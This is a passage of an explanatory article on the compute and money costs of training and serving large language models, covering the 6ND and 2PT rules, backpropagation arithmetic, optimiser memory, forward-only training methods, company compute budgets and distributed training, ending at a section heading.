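# The cost of training and running large AI models, and what it means for safety

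## What training and running a model involve

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts these numbers to improve its predictions. During inference, the developer keeps the numbers fixed and runs the model on whatever users send it. Both consist almost entirely of arithmetic on specialised chips, and together they cost the biggest companies billions of dollars a year. This expense limits who can build the most capable systems. The split between training and inference affects what safety work costs and how much a government can learn about AI by monitoring training alone.

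### One sentence through a training step

The model's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or collectively its weights. Text enters the model as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. If the training text contains the sentence "The ferry to the island leaves at noon," software cuts it into about nine tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model.

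The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. In the attention part, each token's list picks up information from the tokens before it, so the list for "leaves" comes to include information about a ferry. The other part processes each token separately. Both parts mainly multiply the lists by matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, and the entries in those tables are the parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts seven main matrix multiplications in a layer and treats most other operations as using too little compute to matter. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns each list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The whole computation, from input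 to output, is called the forward pass.

Since the sentence is already complete, the model can predict at every position at once: what follows "The", what follows "The ferry", and so on. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. At one position it is

$$L = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If "noon" had a probability of 0.05 after "leaves at", the loss there is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.7.

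Next comes the backward pass, which goes through the layers in reverse and works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The gradient is the full set of these slopes. An optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into changes, then moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the weight update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

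where *w* is one parameter and *η* sets the size of the step. Most developers use a refinement, Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its past gradients and one of their squares. This takes memory. *Computational Foundations*, a chapter from an online course, does the sum for numbers of 32 bits: a parameter needs 4 bytes when the model only runs and 16 bytes in training, before the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

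Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of text, which may hold millions of tokens, and updates the weights once for the whole batch.

### The same model answering a user

Serving means running a finished model for its users. When a user types "When does the ferry to the island leave?", the system first runs a forward pass over the whole question, a stage that engineers call prefill. This produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, perhaps "At", appends it to the text and runs another forward pass to get the token after that, until the reply ends. A key–value cache stores intermediate results so that the system doesn't repeat the work on earlier tokens each time. Serving involves no loss calculation or backward pass, and the weights don't change.

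Processing the tokens of the question takes arithmetic too, which matters when a user pastes in a long document and wants a one-line answer. During training, a chip can work on every position of a text in parallel, but it has to generate a reply one token at a time, which can leave much of its capacity idle.

Training begins with pretraining, which runs the step described above over trillions of tokens of general text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has to generate these attempts as text, so this kind of training involves a good deal of inference. "Inference" is therefore a broader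 term than "serving", because a laboratory also runs models to produce training data and to test them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study notes to an interview about the economics of AI hardware, divides a model's total compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference.

### Operations, chips and two cost rules

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves every total. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, counts them as two, as chip makers do in their specifications. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures its speed. Writers abbreviate both in nearly the same way, so it is worth checking which one a figure refers to.

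Large AI models are trained and run on accelerator chips, which perform many multiplications at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Computing capacity is often measured in equivalents of one Nvidia GPU, the H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.25 to 2.2 million.

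No chip sustains its advertised peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes to useful work, so a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The rest is lost because the chip has to wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some work does not divide evenly. Among the older systems in Epoch AI's guide, utilisation in training ranged from about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

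Two rules of thumb carry most of the accounting. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, in the prompt or in the reply. The 2 is one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass accounts for the other 4. With *P* for parameters, *D* for training tokens and *T* for tokens served,

$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6PD \qquad\qquad C_{\text{serving}} \approx 2PT$$

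EleutherAI, an open research group, calls the training formula the basic equation for the compute needed to train a transformer. Both formulas leave out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another, which is small for short texts and grows with length.

An invented example makes the sizes easier to hold on to. The worked model has 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. It corresponds to no real product, and its numbers are round for convenience. Its training compute is

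$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million would take 3.75 million weight updates. Running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An exchange in which a user sends 1,500 tokens and gets 500 back therefore takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the training run uses as much compute as about 22 billion such exchanges.

The worked model is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the second part of a layer with several parallel versions of it, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few of them. Only the active parameters, those a given token passes through, count in the two rules. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, would need about as many operations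 per token as the worked model, but it would still need memory for the full trillion. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is 2,000 gigabytes, compared with 200 for the worked model and the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. The chips also have to pass tokens between them to reach the right experts. The total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to compute without the active count.

### Who needs a lifetime bill

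A model's lifetime compute is the compute used to train it and to serve it until its developer retires it. Multiplying this by the price per operation gives the model's lifetime cost. The developer needs to estimate that cost when deciding how large a model to build and how long to train it, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. It also has to set a price per token before it knows how many tokens it will sell.

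Investors want to know whether revenue will cover these costs. In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) finds from the stock-market filing of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the company's revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Because that spending includes training new models, the ratio understates what Anthropic earns on serving alone. The company could raise the ratio immediately by stopping training, but it would presumably lose its customers to a better model later.

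Cost helps a regulator estimate which organisations can afford a frontier model, one at or near the current limit of capability. It also helps in judging whether the training compute of a single run, which legal compute thresholds use, is the right quantity to monitor. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that the run behind a released model is only the last step of a long process. The company first runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how a laboratory allocates its compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures.

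Safety teams have to argue for their share of compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week and relies on the company's own classification. Safety work's share of all the company's compute, including serving, would be lower. Safety teams also need to know whether a measure adds to the cost of developing a model or of running it. A test before release is a fixed cost, while a monitor that checks every reply costs more as the model is used more.

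### What "training versus inference" can mean

People compare the cost of training with the cost of inference in at least three ways, and a claim that is true for one comparison is often false for another.

Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it, 6 FLOP per parameter against 2, whatever the model's size. A generated token may still cost more than a training token, because generation leaves so much of a chip's capacity idle.

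*Cost over one model's life.* Training takes a fixed amount of compute and serving takes more as use grows, so the ratio between them depends on how many tokens the model handles before it is retired. Setting 6*PD* equal to 2*PT* gives *T* = 3*D*, so serving has used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the worked model, that is 45 trillion tokens. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the model reaches that total in 45 days. With one million such users it needs more than twelve years, and its developer will have replaced it long before then. Heavy use spreads the training cost over more tokens, but the developer pays for serving each time. Epoch AI accepts that inference is a per-use cost but argues that the burden may not last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly.

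A company's yearly spending covers several models of different ages, along with all its experiments. The table draws on two Epoch AI compilations, one for OpenAI and one for three other developers. The last two developers in the table are Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they went public.

| Company and period | Compute for making models | Compute for inference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
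| OpenAI, 2024 | $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research | $1.8 billion | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 3.7 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 20 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic rows are based on press reports, and Epoch AI describes its Anthropic estimates as somewhat speculative. A ratio near three in this table is unrelated to the factor of three in the cost per token. Z.ai's ratio of 20 is mostly due to its having few paying customers so far, with revenue of $27 million in those six months.

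The shares of compute going to research and development (R&D) and to serving customers also don't move in one direction. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute went mainly to R&D in 2024 and was split about evenly in 2025. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The table puts inference at about 40% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, but the two figures come from different kinds of source and may not separate inference from R&D in the same way.

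Fast growth also makes training a larger share of a company's yearly spending than of a model's lifetime cost. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. For example, a company might train one model a year, each at four times the cost of the last, and serve each model only in the year after training it. If serving each model costs as much as training it did, the company spends four dollars on training for every dollar on inference in any given year, because it is training a new model while serving the previous one, which cost a quarter as much.

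## Counting the operations in a training step

Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes 2, because of how a layer multiplies matrices. These multiplications make up nearly all of a large model's arithmetic, so the ratio for the whole model is close to the ratio for one layer.

### One layer, forward and backward

A layer receives a table of numbers *X*, with one row per token, and multiplies it by its weight matrix *W* to get an output table *Y*:

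$$Y = XW$$

If a layer takes 4 tokens with 3 input numbers each and produces 2 output numbers per token, then *X* has 4 rows and 3 columns, *W* has 3 rows and 2 columns, and *Y* has 4 rows and 2 columns. Each of the 8 entries in *Y* is a sum of 3 products, which takes 3 multiplications and 3 additions if the running total starts at zero. The forward pass through this layer therefore takes 8 × 6 = 48 operations.

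When the backward pass reaches the layer, it has already computed how fast the loss changes with each entry of *Y*, a table of slopes called *G*. The layer uses *G* to compute a slope for each of its weights, which the optimiser will use, and a slope for each of its inputs. The layer below can't start its own backward computation without the input slopes, because its outputs were this layer's inputs.

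A single connection shows where these slopes come from. Suppose an input of 3 meets a weight of 0.5, so that the connection adds 1.5 to an output, and suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of that output. Raising the weight slightly raises the output 3 times as much, so the loss has a slope of 3 × 2 = 6 with respect to the weight. Raising the input slightly raises the output half as much, which gives a slope of 0.5 × 2 = 1 with respect to the input. Adding up these contributions over all the connections takes two more matrix multiplications:

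$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = X^{\top} G \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = G W^{\top}$$

The symbol ⊤ means that the rows and columns of a table change places.

| Multiplication | Shapes | Entries in the result | Products in each entry | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs, *XW* | 4×3 by 3×2 | 8 | 3 | 48 |
| Weight gradient, *X*⊤*G* | 3×4 by 4×2 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| Input gradient, *GW*⊤ | 4×2 by 2×3 | 12 | 2 | 48 |

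The backward pass takes 96 operations, twice as many as the forward pass, and the total is 144. Each of the three tables takes 48 operations. The three counts would be equal for any choice of sizes, because each combination of one token, one input and one output contributes exactly one multiplication and one addition to each table. Here there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations.

*Backward Pass*, a programming tutorial, writes out the same computation in code for a two-layer network. Its handwritten gradients match the ones that JAX, Google's numerical software, derives automatically. Programmers rarely write a backward pass themselves, but the software performs the same two multiplications for every weight matrix.

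### From one layer to a whole training run

The small layer has 6 parameters and took 48 operations to process 4 tokens in the forward pass, which is 2 per parameter per token. Its backward pass took 4. Larger matrices give the same figures, so a model with *P* parameters takes

$$2P + 4P = 6P$$

operations for each training token, and 6*PD* for *D* tokens. Researchers usually write *N* for the number of parameters, so the rule is widely known as "6ND".

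For the worked model, one batch of 4 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the whole run takes the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP given earlier.

The rule in this form comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how a model's loss falls as its size, data and compute grow. They estimated that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and that training takes 6*NBS* operations in total, where *B* is the batch size in tokens and *S* is the number of weight updates, so *BS* is the number of tokens processed.

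Their *N* leaves out the embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that stands for each token at the start of the forward pass. Fetching a row from this table takes no multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues also found that leaving the table out gave a cleaner relationship between size and loss. The exclusion matters for small models. One with 12 layers and lists of 768 numbers has about 85 million other parameters, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens adds another 38 million. In a large model it hardly matters. The worked model could have 80 layers and lists of 10,240 numbers (its width), and the approximation used by Kaplan and colleagues,

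$$P \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

then gives 101 billion parameters. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would add 1 billion.

The figure of 2 operations per parameter also assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. Image networks often break this assumption because they slide one small filter across a whole picture. Applying a set of filters with 2,000 weights at 40,000 positions takes about 160 million operations, but the rule gives 4,000. Epoch AI therefore recommends the more exact count of 2 operations per connection. A language model that passed each token through the same layers several times would need the same correction.

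### What the optimiser adds

Of the 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 belong to the forward pass and 4 to the backward pass. A common explanation wrongly assigns 2 of the backward pass's operations to the weight update, which is separate and takes very little computation.

The optimiser updates the weights only once per batch, while the forward and backward passes process every token. The mistake is understandable because the simplest update does take 2 operations per parameter, one to multiply the slope by the step size and one to add the result to the weight. For Adam, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla (2021), writing for Epoch AI, count about 18 operations per parameter, though an efficient implementation might save a few.

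In the worked model, Adam performs 18 operations on each of 100 billion parameters, or 1.8 × 10¹² per update. The rest of the step takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸, over a million times as many. Adam would account for half of the arithmetic only if a batch contained 3 tokens, since 18*P* equals 6*P* times 3. Real batches are far larger. Kaplan and colleagues used about half a million tokens per batch in most of their runs, with models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. The optimiser does use significant memory, which affects how many chips a run needs.

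### Measuring the ratio

Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested the 2:1 ratio between the backward and forward passes by running small networks under a profiler, a tool that records the operations a program carries out on a chip. They counted the weight update as part of the backward pass. With that definition, they expected and found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, depending on the network and the batch size.

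The network with the lowest ratio of backward to forward operations took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and had 99.9% of its weights in the first layer. Its ratio fell to 1:1 as the batch grew. The first layer needs a gradient for its weights but not for the pixels, so the software can skip one of the two backward multiplications.

The highest ratio, 3:1, came from a network with a single input number, which put nearly all the weights in later layers. It occurred with very small batches, because a weight update after every few examples took about as many operations as a forward pass. With larger batches the ratio fell towards 2:1. A convolutional network, which slides filters across an image, showed no visible change with batch size, because each weight was used in so many operations per image that the update added little to the total. Adding layers to a convolutional network moved the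 ratio from well below 2:1 towards 2:1, as the first layer's share of the operations shrank.

Neither exception matters much for a large language model. Its batches hold millions of tokens, and even its first layer has to compute an input gradient, because the layer's inputs come from the embedding table, which is also being trained.

The profiler's counts were sometimes wrong, though. In a related set of experiments, Hobbhahn ran 13 image classifiers on an Nvidia P100, an older GPU. Several tools gave similar counts for the forward pass, but the profiler, the only one that could also count the backward pass, recorded some operations as zero and counted others repeatedly, in one case 16 times. Its count per image also changed with the batch size, which should have made no difference. Hobbhahn deleted the duplicates but couldn't restore the missing operations. After that, most backward-to-forward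 ratios were near 2:1. The main outliers, MobileNet and EfficientNet, use a layer type that the profiler probably miscounted.

These experiments are a useful check on the algebra, but they would be weak evidence on their own because the networks classified images and Hobbhahn had to decide which entries were errors. The case for the 2:1 ratio rests mainly on the sizes of the matrix multiplications, which anyone can count.

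### When the multiplier isn't 6

Some training runs skip a multiplication, and others do one twice. The table gives the operations per parameter for each token.

| Kind of run | Forward pass | Repeated forward pass | Input gradients | Weight gradients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Ordinary training | 2 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Most weights frozen | 2 | – | 2 | – | 4 |
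| Full recomputation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Developers often adapt a finished model to a new task by freezing its weights and training a small number of new ones. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, LoRA, which adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices to each large frozen matrix. For a matrix of 10,240 by 10,240, this can replace 105 million trainable numbers with about 330,000, or 0.3%. The computation needed for training falls by only about a third. Training no longer requires gradients for the frozen weights, but the input gradients must still pass back through every frozen layer to reach the new weights in earlier layers. The computation falls further only if the trainable weights are all near the model's output, since the backward pass can then stop early. The larger saving is in memory, because the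 optimiser keeps running averages only for the weights that change.

Recomputation has the opposite effect, using extra arithmetic to save memory. The weight gradient *X*⊤*G* contains *X*, the layer's inputs from the forward pass, so the software must keep those inputs until the backward pass reaches the layer. With dozens of layers and many tokens, they can fill a chip's memory. The software can store the inputs at only a few points, discard the rest, and rerun the forward pass from the nearest stored point to recover them when needed. If it does this for the whole model, each token takes 8 operations per parameter, and the worked model's training run grows from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

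Many systems recompute only selected parts, so they perform between 6*PD* and 8*PD* operations. FlashAttention, widely used software for the attention step, recomputes the scores that compare tokens, so the backward pass of that step takes about 2.5 times as many operations as the forward pass. Published figures for training compute are therefore slightly ambiguous. Two developers could train identical models on identical data and report totals a third apart, because one counted repeated work and the other used 6*PD*. The lower figure is better for comparing models, while the higher one includes all the operations the chips performed.

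Long texts break the rule in a different way, because no parameter takes part when attention compares tokens with one another. From the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give for the forward pass, the size of this extra work relative to the 2*P* rule is

$$\frac{\text{attention comparisons}}{\text{arithmetic with parameters}} \approx \frac{n}{12d}$$

where *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the model's width. Kaplan and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens and mostly studied models wide enough for the fraction to be small, so they dropped it.

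For the worked model, with a width of 10,240, the comparisons add about 7% to the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens. At about 123,000 tokens they double the total, and at a million tokens they take eight times as much arithmetic as the parameters do. If the developer trained on 14 trillion tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens and on the last trillion in texts of 123,000 tokens, the run would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13% more than the rule gives.

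Narrow models are affected at shorter text lengths. At a width of 768, texts of 8,192 tokens already add almost 90% to the 6*ND* count. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, abandoned 6*ND* for this reason. They trained 672 models to compare transformers with xLSTM, a design whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, and 6*ND* would have hidden this difference. With an exact count, the best transformer for a given compute budget became smaller as texts grew longer, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

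Attention comparisons are also matrix multiplications, and each needs two more in the backward pass. Long texts therefore increase the arithmetic per token by about the same factor in training as in running the model. Training still takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model over the same text, even when the figures of 6 and 2 are both too low. Reinforcement learning changes this ratio because the model first has to generate the text it learns from.

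### Why a gradient is so cheap

The obvious way to get a gradient, the method of finite differences, takes vastly more computation than three forward passes. It measures how the loss depends on each parameter by raising that parameter slightly, running the model again and seeing how much the loss changed. This needs one forward pass for every parameter, plus one for the unchanged model.

For the worked model, that would take 100 billion forward passes of 2 × 10¹¹ operations each, or 2 × 10²² operations per token. Processing 450 tokens, about a page of text, would use up the compute for the entire training run. The answer would also be slightly wrong. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains that rounding errors dominate the result when the change in a parameter is very small, while a larger change introduces error because the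 function curves.

Computing a function's gradient takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the function alone, however many variables there are. This is now known as the cheap gradient principle. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who complained in 1982 of the common belief that computing a function of *n* variables and its gradient takes *n* + 1 times as much computation as the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5.

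Backpropagation achieves this by reusing intermediate results. Griewank gives an example in which two inputs, *u*₀ and *u*₁, produce *u*₂, then *u*₁ and *u*₂ produce *u*₃, and *u*₂ and *u*₃ produce the result, *u*₄. A change in *u*₁ can reach *u*₄ by three routes: through *u*₂, through *u*₃, or through *u*₂ and then *u*₃. Multiplying the slopes along every route and adding the results takes 7 multiplications for the two inputs together. Working backwards takes 4, because one first finds how strongly *u*₃ affects the result, uses that to find the total effect of *u*₂, and then uses both to find the effects of *u*₁ and *u*₀. In a deep network the number of routes typically grows exponentially with depth, but the backward method handles each connection only once.

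Several people discovered this method independently. Griewank credits an earlier group that modelled chemical processes and Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student who thought of it in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague asked for an example of a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself.

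Baur and Strassen (1983), in *The Complexity of Partial Derivatives*, proved a precise version. Suppose a computation uses *A* additions or subtractions, *S* multiplications by fixed constants and *M* other multiplications or divisions. Then one can compute the result and all its partial derivatives with at most

$$2A + M \text{ additions}, \qquad 2S \text{ multiplications by constants}, \qquad 3M \text{ other multiplications}$$

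where "additions" includes subtractions and "multiplications" includes divisions. The small layer from earlier used 24 additions and 24 multiplications in its forward pass. In training, its weights are variables, so *A* = *M* = 24 and *S* = 0. The bound is 72 additions and 72 multiplications, 144 in all, exactly the number that the matrices gave. If the weights are frozen they count as constants, so *A* = *S* = 24 and *M* = 0, and the bound falls to 96. Per token and parameter, these totals are the familiar 6 and 4.

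In the worst case, a computation made up entirely of multiplications, the bound is 4 times the number of operations in the function. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem with a factor of 5. The original result covers only functions built from the four arithmetic operations, but neural networks also use exponentials and functions with sharp corners, where there is no single slope. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* that, for programs of this kind, backpropagation as programmers use it takes at most 5 times as much computation as the function, whatever the number of parameters.

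The principle depends on the loss being a single number. Computing the slope of each of 100,000 output probabilities with respect to every parameter would take backward work that grows with the number of outputs, and Griewank stresses that no shortcut exists in general. Automatic differentiation also has a forward version, which computes slopes during the forward pass. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the forward version needs *n* passes to compute the full gradient of a function with *n* inputs and one output, while the backward version needs one. Backpropagation requires more memory in exchange, since its record of intermediate results can grow with the number of operations.

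### Training without a backward pass

Baur and Strassen's theorem sets an upper limit on the number of operations needed to compute an exact gradient, but it doesn't rule out training without one. If a developer could train with forward passes alone, the software would not have to store each layer's inputs, and chips set up only for serving could be used for training.

The simplest such method changes all the parameters at once. It picks a random direction *u*, moves the parameters a small distance *ε* along it and then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

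$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(w + \varepsilon u) - L(w - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\, u$$

The optimiser moves toward the side with the lower loss. Each step needs two forward passes, or 4*P* operations per token, so it appears to need a third fewer operations than backpropagation.

In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) used only forward passes to train a language model with 355 million parameters from scratch. The loss stalled near 8.5, while ordinary backpropagation with AdamW, a variant of Adam, brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 8.5 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and a loss of 3.0 means about 1 in 20. Running the forward-only method for longer would have helped little, because it made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps.

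The problem is that a random direction in a space with so many dimensions has almost nothing to do with the direction of the gradient. Cosine similarity measures the agreement between two directions, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For one random direction and *P* trainable parameters, its expected size is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi P}}$$

The similarity is 0.00004 for the 355-million-parameter model and would be 0.0000025 for the worked model. Averaging over many random directions improves the estimate, but the number of directions needed to reach a given similarity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. To reach 0.1, the worked model would need about a billion directions per update, each requiring two forward passes. That moves the amount of computation back towards what finite differences require.

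Forward-only training is easier in fine-tuning. When Ma and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter with 790,000 parameters, the expected similarity was about 20 times higher than in pretraining. The model also starts out with most of the abilities it needs. The appeal of forward-only training here is that it uses less memory. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) estimate in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* that training OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, takes about 600 gigabytes with Adam and 60 with forward passes alone. They acknowledge that forward-only methods have converged more slowly. Their method makes fewer updates and tries many more random directions for each, which reduces total compute compared with earlier forward-only methods.

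Pretraining with only forward passes can work if the developer tests enough changes to the weights. Sarkar and colleagues use evolution strategies, which create many slightly altered copies of a model, score each one and move the weights towards the copies that did best. They trained a small language model that calculates only in whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies per update. On unseen text it scored 3.40 bits per byte, where lower is better, against 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. This is a good result for a method without gradients, but the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, and large language models score below 1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that pretraining needs large populations and that methods with just two forward passes per update are unsuitable for it.

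At larger scale, *EA4LLM* (2025) reports steadily falling losses when training models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters by an evolutionary method. It also reports using less than a quarter of the usual memory for models of 4 billion parameters or more. The paper notes that the method may learn less from each example than backpropagation does, because every update needs several forward evaluations. The falling losses show that the method learns, but not that it needs fewer operations than backpropagation to reach a given loss.

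Ma and colleagues found a more practical use for forward passes by keeping backpropagation. In their system, a training machine computes the exact gradient as usual, while idle serving chips use random directions to estimate the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The optimiser uses the curvature to decide how far to move each parameter, and a rough estimate is enough. With 770 million parameters, the system took 3.9 hours to reach the loss that AdamW reached in 7.5 hours and 20,000 updates. The gain is in time on the training machine, since the standard setting adds 1,024 forward evaluations to each update and the researchers simulated the serving chips on the training hardware. Each training token still goes through a full forward and backward pass, at 6 operations per parameter.

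## Turning operations into machines and money

Training takes three times as many operations per token as running a model, but developers pay for chips by the hour, and the amount of useful arithmetic a chip does in an hour varies widely. Training needs thousands of closely connected chips and keeps them fairly busy, while chips generating replies spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. With typical figures, generating a token therefore costs about a third more than training on one, even though it takes a third of the operations.

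### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most developers train in mixed precision. The chips multiply 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, while the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because a single update is often too small to register in 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used way to split this data among chips, counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter with the Adam optimiser.

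| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Worked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 200 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit copy | 4 | 400 GB |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 400 GB |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 400 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,600 GB |

Training entirely in 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per parameter, so mixed precision speeds up the arithmetic without reducing this total. A company that only serves the example model needs 200 gigabytes for the weights, or 100 if it rounds them to 8 bits. Three H100s can hold the 200-gigabyte version, while the 1.6 terabytes of data structures used in training would fill twenty.

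Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. In *ZeRO*'s example, the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 take only 3 gigabytes, but standard software could not train the model on a 32-gigabyte GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, training needs 24 gigabytes before counting activations and working space, which don't fit in the remaining 8. In large runs, activations can take a much larger share of memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a setup in which the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages, divided among many chips, made up only 16% of the memory used on each.

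The 16 bytes per parameter are a convention, and developers can use fewer. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compresses the optimiser's numbers to reduce the total to 7 bytes per parameter, or 5 if the software discards each gradient right after using it, with no loss of model quality. The worked model would then need 500 to 700 gigabytes to train, still several times what it needs for serving.

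### One large cluster or many small groups

Twenty H100s have enough memory to train the model in the worked example, but at 40% utilisation they would take about 36 years. Training it in 60 days requires about 4,300 chips. The developer therefore makes many copies of the model, spreads each copy over a group of chips, and gives each copy a different part of every batch. The gradients have to be averaged across all the copies before any copy's weights can be updated.

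*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) explains that in a common method of averaging gradients, each of *N* participants sends and receives 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient. For the worked model, this is nearly 400 gigabytes per copy. If each copy occupies 32 chips, every chip exchanges about 12.5 gigabytes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the links between H100 servers at 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. The exchange therefore takes about a quarter of a second, while 4,300 chips take about 1.4 seconds to do the arithmetic for one update. Much of the exchange can happen while the backward pass is still running.

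The chips within a copy also pass intermediate results to one another in every layer, so their layout matters even inside one building. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that assigning a job to random servers in a 512-GPU cluster can slow training by a factor of two or three, because the network becomes congested.

Serving has no gradients to average, so, as Erdil points out, a copy of the model can handle a user's request without communicating with any other copy. A company can put one copy in Virginia and another in Singapore, and add more as demand grows. Erdil's calculations favour groups of about 8 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and about 54 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Both groups are tiny compared with a training cluster. Mixture-of-experts models benefit from larger groups because different requests use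 different experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, but as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains, a large batch of requests needs nearly all of them.

### Training across distant sites

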